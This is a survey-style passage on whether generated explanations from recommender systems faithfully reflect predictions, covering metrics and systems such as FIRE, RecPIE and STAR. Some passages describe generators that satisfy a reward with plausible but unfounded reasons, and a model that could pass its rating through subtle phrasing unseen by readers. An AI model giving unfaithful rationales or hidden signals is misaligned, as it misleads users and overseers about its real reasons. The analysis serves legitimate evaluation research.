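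The language model and the inference model disagree about which system is best. In clothing, beauty, sports and phones, XRec has the highest precision according to the language model and the lowest according to the inference model. For phones, NRT ranks last according to the language model and first according to the inference model. Kabongo and Guigue point out that a system can raise its precision by writing a few statements that are common in the data. NRT seems to have done this, since its explanations covered only 3.67% of the statements in the phone reviews, according to the inference model. Kabongo and Guigue also note that the language model checks each statement against the whole paragraph, while the inference model compares only one pair at a time, and they found the language model's results more stable.

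Another score subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, using the most favourable match for each statement. It can therefore miss contradictions. "The material is luxurious" contradicts "the material feels cheap", but it is unrelated to the statement about the size, so its score would be about zero. Even so, the average precision of XRec's explanations on this score is negative in four of the five categories, which means that for many statements even the most favourable match was a contradiction.

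### Why a BERTScore of 0.9 can accompany unsupported statements

The same explanations reached BERTScores between 0.81 and 0.90. Kabongo and Guigue call the difference between these scores and the low precision dramatic, but part of it comes from the scale.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed the measure to give credit for paraphrases that share no words with the reference. A pretrained language model turns every word of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Each word in the generated text then counts as much as its best match in the reference:

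$$P_{BERT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \max_{i}\ \cos(g_j, r_i)$$

where $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the vectors of the generated words and $r_i$ is the vector of reference word $i$. Recall does the same from the reference's side, and the usual score is the F1 of the two.

In theory, such similarities can range from −1 to 1, but in practice even unrelated texts score high. In *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user compared "who are you" with "look at the dogs" and got an F1 of 0.875. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They compute the average score $b$ of a million random sentence pairs and replace a raw score $s$ by

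$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

so that unrelated sentences score about 0. In an example from PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the description of the official software, rescaling turns 0.959 into 0.759. This implies a value of about 0.83 for $b$ with the standard English model.

If Kabongo and Guigue used that model without rescaling, as their high values suggest, 0.81 would rescale to −0.13 and 0.90 to 0.41. The lowest scores would then be no better than those of random sentence pairs. Xie and colleagues reported BERTScores between −0.21 and 0.23 for the four systems without a topic word, presumably after rescaling. On the raw scale, these would be about 0.80 to 0.87. The two studies therefore found a similar degree of resemblance, although Kabongo and Guigue's numbers look much better.

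The template probably raises the scores too. If the reference and the generated paragraph both begin with "The user would appreciate this product because", those words match almost perfectly regardless of what follows.

BERTScore is still a poor check on facts, even after rescaling. In an example from Sani and colleagues, a guest loved "the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view". The text "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I" gets a raw score of 0.94, although it swaps the adjectives and is ungrammatical.

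### One unseen review as the standard

Kabongo and Guigue attribute the low precision to frequent hallucination, meaning that the systems invent content the evidence doesn't support. But the evidence is a single review that the system has never seen. A customer makes about five statements about a product with many more features, and another customer would mention different features, so a true statement about the sweater's pockets can lower precision if the review doesn't mention them.

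In one of the hotel reviews shown by Sani and colleagues, a guest wrote that it is "a nice treat to take the boat to town" for shopping or sightseeing. PETER's explanation for the same guest and hotel was "the pool is nice". The pool may well be nice, and PETER could not easily have predicted from a user vector and an item vector that the guest would write about the boat. But the explanation is dull and would suit any hotel with a pool. In real hotel reviews, 98% of the sentences are unique, compared with 8% of PETER's.

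The results depend heavily on which reviews count as evidence. In *Factual and Informative Review Generation for Explainable Recommendation*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested the same four systems on the same three sources of reviews, but counted a text as factual if it entailed any training review of the same product. Between 10.0% and 44.5% of the texts passed, while only 1.4% to 8.2% entailed the one true review. PETER's result for restaurants rose from 7.9% to 44.5%.

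This standard has a different weakness, which is that a text has to entail only one of the roughly 50 reviews each hotel has in this data, and a short review such as "nice rooms" is easy to match. Even so, more than half of the texts from each system matched no review. Some of these may also be true, since a hotel can have a quiet lift that no review mentions. A real test for false statements would need a reliable list of the product's features, like the one *Beyond Factual Correctness* assumes.

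*Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026) also shows that a customer's choice of topics is hard to predict, even when systems can't invent statements. The systems chose from statements that real customers had made about the product. Only 10% to 18% of the best method's top five statements, depending on the category, were among those that the customer in question had made, compared with 7% to 9% for random choice. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the precision of generated explanations, because the matching works differently and many customers made fewer than five statements.) A low score against one review can therefore come from false statements, true statements about other topics, or both, and statement precision doesn't distinguish between these causes.

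Researchers can rewrite the reviews to make better reference texts, but *Disentangling Likes and Dislikes in Personalized Generative Explainable Recommendation* (2024) points out that a language model can drop the complaints when asked to turn a mixed review into a reason why the user would enjoy the product. Kabongo and Guigue use a template that keeps the complaints, but they note that it may not reflect the emphasis users would prefer.

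An alternative is to ask users what would explain a recommendation to them. The dataset *REASONER* (2023) contains explanations labelled by a system's real users, because hired annotators may not know those users' preferences. But users' approval doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that even explanations that aren't factual can persuade users to accept recommendations. Its study therefore included explanations of film recommendations from a generator that couldn't give truthful information about the user's preferences or the recommendation method.

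### Matching the review without explaining the rating

Statement precision and recall measure an explanation's factual consistency with the customer's review. Neither formula includes the predicted rating or anything else the recommender computed, so an explanation could match the review perfectly without being faithful.

Suppose one recommender predicts two stars for the sweater because this customer gives almost everything a low rating. Its explanation says that the material feels poorly made, since that is a common complaint about cheap sweaters. The customer's review supports this statement, so precision is 100%, even though the material had no effect on the prediction. A second recommender predicts five stars because the customer has praised deep pockets before, and its explanation says that the sweater has deep pockets. This is the real reason for the prediction, but precision is zero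 because the customer, annoyed by the material, never mentions the pockets.

*Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) had already evaluated explanations separately against the customer's reasons and the recommender's behavior. Its user-oriented evaluation treats the customer's review as the true reason for the purchase and counts how many features in the explanation the customer praised. Its model-oriented evaluation tests whether the explanation accounts for what the recommender did.

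Xie and colleagues add that reviews can't fully explain ratings, particularly when a model is meant to find patterns that people would miss. A recommender might learn from millions of purchases that people who buy a certain tent tend to like a certain sweater. If no customer knows about this pattern, no review will mention it, and an explanation that correctly gave it as the reason for a recommendation would be marked wrong.

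## 2023–2026: Attempts to tie the sentence to the recommendation

A recommender that imitates customer reviews can generate text that does not reflect what produced its rating. Since 2023, several teams have tried to build systems that tie the text to the recommendation, but they disagree about what the text should be tied to.

### Making the text agree with the rating

A recommender shouldn't predict two stars and then praise the service, but neither shared factors nor joint training prevents this. CER, an extension of PETER, aligns the explanation with the predicted rating. When Kabongo and Guigue compared the two systems, CER's statements matched customers' reviews only about as well as PETER's.

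Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, give the objective of SAER, an earlier system with the same aim. A separate model $f$ reads each generated text $\hat{e}$ and estimates the rating it expresses. Training then reduces the squared difference from the predicted rating $\hat{r}$:

$$L = \sum_{u,i}\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{r}_{u,i} - f(\hat{e}))^2\big]$$

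If the predicted rating is 2 and the text reads like a 4.5-star review, the loss is 6.25. Zhao and colleagues object that biases in the separate model can distort this comparison, and they use mutual information instead. It measures how much uncertainty about the rating $R$ disappears once one has read the explanation $E$:

$$I(R;E) = H(R) - H(R\mid E)$$

With five equally common ratings, the uncertainty $H(R)$ is 2.32 bits. If the texts reveal only whether the rating is at least 4, 1.35 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.97 bits, or 42% of the original uncertainty. If the wording always determines the exact rating, the share is 100%.

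Nobody can compute this quantity directly for free text, so Zhao and colleagues train a small network $T$ to estimate it. The network scores pairs of ratings and texts, and learns to give real pairs higher scores than randomly matched ones:

$$I(R;E) \geq \mathbb{E}_{real}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{random}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

Zhao and colleagues use the estimate as a reward to fine-tune an existing generator by reinforcement learning, much as the bird explainer was trained with the sentence classifier's probability. Two further rewards keep the text readable. One, based on KL divergence, discourages large changes in the generator's behaviour, and the other, based on entropy, encourages varied wording. The table's results for Att2Seq on Yelp reviews show why these two rewards were needed. The second column gives the share of uncertainty about the rating that the text removes.

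| Rewards | Uncertainty removed | Sentiment matches rating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 100% | 85.11% | "Food awesome food amazing amazing delicious delicious" |
| With KL | 69% | 77.81% | "Amazing food" |
| With KL and entropy | 94% | 81.84% | "The food is amazing and the service is top notch" |

The least readable text agrees best with the rating. It indicates a five-star rating but gives little reason for it.

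Before fine-tuning, Att2Seq's texts removed 31% of the uncertainty on Yelp, and their sentiment matched the rating in 51.58% of cases. PETER also improved with fine-tuning. The share of uncertainty its texts removed rose from 20% to 61%, and the share whose sentiment matched the rating rose from 51.88% to 76.78%. Because Att2Seq doesn't predict ratings, Zhao and colleagues compared its texts with the customers' real ratings, so its improvement is in agreement with customers' opinions.

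The fine-tuned Att2Seq's explanations were clearly better at conveying a rating to readers than the original model's explanations or customers' real reviews. Zhao and colleagues showed 25 participants explanations for two businesses and asked which business seemed better. When the ratings were one star apart, participants' choices agreed with the ratings 67.61% of the time for the fine-tuned Att2Seq, 31.43% for the original and 30.00% for the real reviews.

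But an explanation can agree with a prediction without reflecting what caused it. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted rating is 2 and the customer's review reads "the staff was very good". Zhao and colleagues prefer the explanation "the sauce was bland and the texture was too thick", because it could help a user understand the low rating. The objective doesn't require the sauce to have affected the rating, or even to be bland. "The prices are too high" and "the tables are dirty" would fit two stars equally well, so a generator can satisfy the objective by producing a complaint that suits the rating. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it has the same value whether the rating influenced the text, the text influenced the rating, or something else influenced both.

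Zhao and colleagues separately trained generators to write about a given feature of the item. A formula chooses this feature from the 50 most common ones, favouring features that the user often mentions and that other customers praise in the item. On Yelp, fine-tuning one generator raised the share of its texts containing the chosen feature from 34.31% to 85.12%. However, the formula uses review counts and sentiment, not the rating predictor, so, as with NETE, the sentence may reliably name a feature that had no influence on the rating.

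### Giving a language model the recommender's vectors

XRec gives the language model that writes the explanation more information than the final rating. It uses collaborative filtering, which infers a customer's tastes from the behaviour of many customers. A graph neural network turns patterns in this behaviour into vectors for users and items. According to Kabongo and Guigue, an adapter then passes the vectors to the language model, which in their experiments was the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

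This is a closer connection, because the text can depend on the same kind of information a recommender uses to choose products. But the language model still learns what to write from reviews that another language model has rewritten as explanations. If the vectors show that buyers of a certain tent tend to like a sweater, the model may still write "you will like the warm material", because reviewers mention warmth. The pattern would then have influenced both the recommendation and the sentence without being mentioned. Barratt's bird explainer had the same limitation, although it received the classifier's activations. In Kabongo and Guigue's tests, customers' reviews supported at most a third of XRec's statements on average.

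### FIRE: starting from features with names

In FIRE, Sani and colleagues replace unreadable latent factors with named inputs. GPT-4.1-mini reads each training review and extracts a user need and an item feature. For example, from "nice selection of hot and cold dishes" it extracts a desire for variety in dining and the feature "diverse food offerings". A clustering program groups similar needs and similar features, and a language model reads the five phrases closest to each group's centre and names the group.

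For each cluster of needs, the system counts how often the need appears in a user's past reviews and adds up the ratings in those reviews. It computes the same two numbers for an item from each cluster of features. For hotels, 52 clusters of each kind worked best, which gives the predictor 208 numbers. The predictor is an XGBoost model, a large collection of decision trees, and it predicts whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative.

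Using named inputs reduced accuracy only slightly. FIRE's weighted F1 score was 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63 for the best other systems.

To find out which inputs drove a prediction, FIRE uses SHAP, a method from game theory. SHAP assigns each input $j$ its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the inputs could become known:

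$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{j\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected score when it is given only the inputs in $S$. For example, the score for "positive" might start at 0.5. It stays at 0.5 if the model is given only the fact that a guest wants quiet, rises to 0.6 if it is given only the fact that the hotel is quiet, and rises to 0.9 if it is given both. The guest's need adds 0 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.15. The hotel's quietness adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to the whole increase of 0.4.

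FIRE selects the inputs with the largest absolute values and sends their names and the predicted opinion to GPT-4.1-mini. It prompts the model to write 20 to 30 words that mention at most five features and connect one of the user's needs to a feature of the item.

### What FIRE can lose in the wording

Unlike most explanation generators, FIRE estimates what influenced the prediction. But the reader sees only the sentence, which can fail to reflect that estimate in several ways.

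The absolute value removes the direction of a feature's influence. If a hotel's parking counted heavily against it but the overall prediction was positive, "parking" could still be on the list. The prompt, as Sani and colleagues describe it, contains the features' names and the predicted opinion, but not whether each feature raised or lowered the score, so the language model could write that the hotel has convenient parking. Some feature names may indicate the direction, since one positive explanation mentions "some service concerns".

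The names also do not show what the numbers measure. A high count for "dining" may influence the model because it indicates that the hotel has many reviews, and popular hotels tend to get good ratings. FIRE would then produce a sentence praising the food, even though the count mattered as a sign of popularity.

Another problem is that the prompt requires the explanation to connect features to needs, but SHAP values give a separate contribution for each input and don't show that a particular feature satisfies a particular need. One failure that Sani and colleagues list describes an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms as "perfectly matching your expectations for quality and convenient dining". The predictor may have used both the bathrooms and the wish for convenient dining, but the link between them is made up.

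Sani and colleagues also count an explanation as a failure when all the influential inputs describe the user, because it then mentions no feature of the hotel. But such an explanation may be more faithful than one that does. If a guest praises nearly every hotel and the prediction depends mainly on that habit, a sentence about the concierge would be misleading.

Their evaluation wouldn't detect these errors. One measure checks whether the sentiment of the text agrees with the predicted opinion, which they present as a form of faithfulness. FIRE does well on it, as expected, because the prompt includes the predicted opinion. The other measure checks whether the text reflects the need and the feature in the customer's real review. The table gives the results in percent, with needs first and features second. PRAG generates its text from retrieved reviews.

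| System | Hotels | Films | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER | 31 / 14 | 24 / 13 | 35 / 17 |
| PRAG | 46 / 22 | 48 / 36 | 50 / 29 |
| FIRE | 56 / 24 | 57 / 50 | 50 / 26 |

FIRE scores best except on restaurants, where it ties with PRAG on needs and scores lower than PRAG on features. Its sentences cover more topics, which makes a match more likely. For the guest who enjoyed taking the boat to town, FIRE mentioned the location, the amenities, the food and the guest's wish for relaxation, while PETER mentioned only the pool.

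The review is an odd standard here, since Sani and colleagues themselves argue that reviews are poor stand-ins for a model's reasons. A more direct test would compare the features in each sentence with the SHAP list, including the direction of each influence, and then change those inputs to see whether the prediction changes. They report no such test. FIRE's design is a good reason to expect it to be more faithful than PETER, but the results don't measure how much more.

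### RecPIE: explanations that help make the prediction

FIRE still makes its prediction before it writes the sentence. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) reverses the order, using the explanation as an input to the predictor. The paper's system, RecPIE, predicts how a person will rate a place on Google Maps.

An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 receives the places a person has visited, the name of a new place and a learned vector for the person. It writes one reason to recommend the new place and one reason not to. A smaller language model turns both texts into vectors, and the recommender combines these with vectors for the person, the place and the past visits to predict the rating.

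RecPIE learns without any human-written explanations. It rewards a pair of explanations according to the accuracy of the resulting prediction:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + |\hat{y} - y|}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted rating and $y$ the real one. For a real rating of 5, a prediction of 4.83 earns 0.85, while a prediction of 4.09 would earn 0.52. Training alternates between two steps. In one, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write texts that earned high rewards. In the other, the recommender learns to predict ratings better from the current texts.

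In RecPIE, the explanations are part of the predictor's input, whereas NRT would give the same ratings if its decoder were deleted. RecPIE's design resembles the explain-then-predict classifier for e-SNLI, except that its predictor also receives other information about the person and the place.

Wang and colleagues compared RecPIE with 21 other systems, using ratings from the area around Mountain View, California. Of those 21, ExpCTR had the lowest RMSE. Like RecPIE, it uses explanations to make predictions, but it rewards them differently.

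| System | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 predicting ratings directly | 0.3477 |
| ExpCTR | 0.3077 |
| RecPIE with GPT-2 writing the explanations | 0.3045 |
| RecPIE with a quarter of the training data | 0.3037 |
| RecPIE with summaries of past visits | 0.3008 |
| RecPIE | 0.2976 |

RecPIE's error was 3.28% lower than ExpCTR's. Compared with the best other system on each measure, RecPIE also reduced mean absolute error by 3.56% and raised AUC, which measures how well a system separates high ratings from low ones, by 1.67%. The gains were larger for people with unusual tastes.

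Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the language model's reasoning, because models that reason better produced larger gains and summaries worked less well than explanations. But summaries still gave about two thirds of the improvement over ExpCTR, so much of the benefit on this dataset seems to come from adding text of some kind, whether or not it gives a reason for visiting the new place. Reasons mattered more on other datasets. The RMSE was 0.173 with explanations and 0.197 with summaries for hotels on TripAdvisor, and 0.165 and 0.208 for films on Amazon.

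A text can also help the predictor in ways a reader wouldn't notice. The reward depends only on accuracy, so the language model could learn to write "perfectly complements" for likely five-star ratings and "fits" for likely four-star ones. The recommender could then use this difference and ignore the stated reason. Kumar and Talukdar's objection to explaining first also applies here, since the generator can pass on its own guess through its phrasing. RecPIE's training limits how far the language model can drift from its original behaviour, which may make a strange code less likely but wouldn't prevent a subtle one.

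### RecPIE's two kinds of faithfulness

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness doesn't guarantee faithfulness, so they tested faithfulness separately. They use "model-side faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation reflects the way the recommender reached its prediction.

In their first test, the researchers removed one place from a person's history, kept the explanation fixed and measured how much the predicted rating changed. They then divided the change for places the explanation mentioned by the change for places it didn't. For example, RecPIE explained a recommendation of a Japanese tapas restaurant by the person's visits to Joy Sushi and Yugen Ramen. If removing Joy Sushi changed the predicted rating by 0.17 and removing a burger restaurant changed it by 0.10, the ratio would be 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the places mentioned had no more influence on the rating than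 the others.

In the second test, they replaced one place in the history with a place someone else had visited, and generated a new explanation and prediction. They measured the correlation between the size of the change in the text and the size of the change in the rating.

| System | Ratio for mentioned places | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|
| PETER | 1.04 | 0.644 |
| LLM2ER-EQR | 1.16 | 0.748 |
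| ExpCTR | 1.35 | 0.734 |
| TallRec | 1.49 | 0.801 |
| RecPIE | 1.71 | 0.798 |

The ratio is better evidence than the correlation because it comes from changing the recommender's input. Places that RecPIE mentions matter more to its ratings than places it leaves out, and the gap is wider than in the other systems. The correlation is harder to interpret because RecPIE's recommender reads the new explanation before it makes the new prediction. A larger change in the text should therefore produce a larger change in the rating, even if the text gives false reasons. TallRec, which predicts with a fine-tuned language model, had practically the same correlation.

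Neither test changes the stated reason. RecPIE wrote that the visits to the two Japanese restaurants show an appreciation for "authentic Japanese flavors". The first test can confirm that the visits mattered, but the recommender might have responded to the restaurants' prices or location. Wu and Mooney's tests had a similar gap. RecPIE's design would allow a closer check, since researchers could change only "authentic Japanese flavors" to "low prices" in the explanation and predict the rating again.

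User-side faithfulness, the other kind, is how well an explanation captures a person's own reasons for a choice. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers sometimes call this plausibility. On the REASONER dataset, RecPIE's explanations covered 29.8% of the aspects in users' own reasons, compared with 28.2% for PETER, the best of the other systems on this measure. Wang and colleagues also picked four cases with an obvious reason, including the one with the Japanese restaurants. The explanations from RecPIE and the four systems they compared it with all named the relevant past visits in every case.

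In a study, 566 people imagined that they had visited ten places and chose the most informative of five explanations for a new one. They chose RecPIE's explanation 61.5% of the time, PETER's 16.6%, and that of Llama 3 without further training 10.2%. They chose the explanation from a version of RecPIE that learned nothing from the recommendation task 9.1% of the time. Training on predictions apparently made the explanations much more convincing. But the participants were judging explanations based on an invented history, and they could not know what the recommender had computed.

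A platform also has to choose which explanations to show users. For a person who often visited restaurants and drinks shops, RecPIE predicted a rating of 4.83 for a coffee shop, Red Rock Coffee. One of its texts recommended the shop for its community events, while the other said that its "busy, event-heavy atmosphere" might be "too chaotic and noisy". Both texts went into the prediction, though the recommender gave far more attention to the positive one. Showing the user only the positive text would leave out part of what the prediction was based on.

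### Choosing statements instead of writing them

Kabongo and colleagues proposed taking short statements from customers' reviews, ranking them for each customer and product, and showing the top few as the explanation, instead of generating text freely.

The ranking is meaningful only if each statement is explanatory, atomic and unique. An explanatory statement describes something about the product that could affect a customer's experience, such as "the product is easy to use" but not "the product arrived while I was on vacation". An atomic statement gives one opinion about one aspect, whereas "the product is fun and easy to use" gives two and could be half right. Uniqueness prevents statements with the same meaning, such as "the product is fun" and "the product is enjoyable", from taking up two places in the same list.

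One language model extracts candidates for such statements from a review, and a second removes unsuitable ones. People who checked samples judged 92% to 96% of the remaining statements explanatory and 81% to 94% atomic. Further models find paraphrases and merge them, which reduced the number of different statements about toys from 472,843 to 281,664. The resulting benchmark, STAR, covers toys, clothing, beauty products and sports equipment on Amazon.

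Kabongo and colleagues rank the statements in two ways. In global-level ranking, a system chooses from all statements about all products in the category, so it may pick one that suits the customer but was never made about the product. In item-level ranking, it chooses only from statements about the product itself, so it only has to predict which of them this customer would make. A toy has 57 such statements on average.

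They compared two trained models, BPER+ and ExpGCN, with methods that only count statements. One counts how often the customer has made each statement before, another how often reviewers of the product have made it, and a third how often it appears in the whole dataset. The table shows ExpGCN, the better of the trained models, and the best counting method in each case. NDCG@10 has a maximum of 1 and is higher when the customer's own statements appear near the top of the first ten.

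| Category | Dataset-wide, counting | Dataset-wide, ExpGCN | Item-level, counting | Item-level, ExpGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 0.094 | 0.101 | 0.270 | 0.186 |
| Clothing | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Beauty | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Sports | 0.079 | 0.086 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

ExpGCN does slightly better than counting when it chooses from the whole dataset. At item level, counting does far better than ExpGCN for toys and about as well elsewhere, and BPER+ does worse than the best counting method in all four categories. Repeating what the customer has said before is usually the strongest simple method at this level. Kabongo and colleagues conclude that the trained models have learned little about individual customers beyond such habits.

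Some of these habits explain very little. Both of the toy reviews that Kabongo and colleagues use to illustrate the extraction yield the neutral statement "the product is a toy". A method that repeats that statement to people who buy toys may often be right, but it doesn't give them a reason to choose a particular toy.

The item-level test is also somewhat artificial. The candidates always include the statements the customer really made, even those nobody else made, which a working recommender couldn't have before the purchase. This may be why counting the product's earlier reviews did worse than random choice at item level, since it puts every statement that only this customer made at the bottom of the list.

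Ranking largely prevents invented claims, because an explanation can't include praise for a router's sound unless a statement about its sound is on the list. Some extraction errors remain. The statements extracted for one jigsaw puzzle describe it as suitable for children aged three to five, too difficult for a three-year-old and too easy for a five-year-old. Kabongo and colleagues list this as a case where the statements contradict the review or add facts to it. A statement such as "the product breaks after some use" can also be accurate for one customer and not for another.

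Kabongo and colleagues leave ratings out of the task, so the ranking method receives a customer and a product but no prediction. It would return the same statements whether a recommender had predicted five stars or one, which means the ranking isn't linked to the recommender's computation. To link them, the predictor would have to compute its rating from the statements, much as FIRE's predictor uses clusters of needs and features, and the system would have to rank each statement by its effect on that rating.
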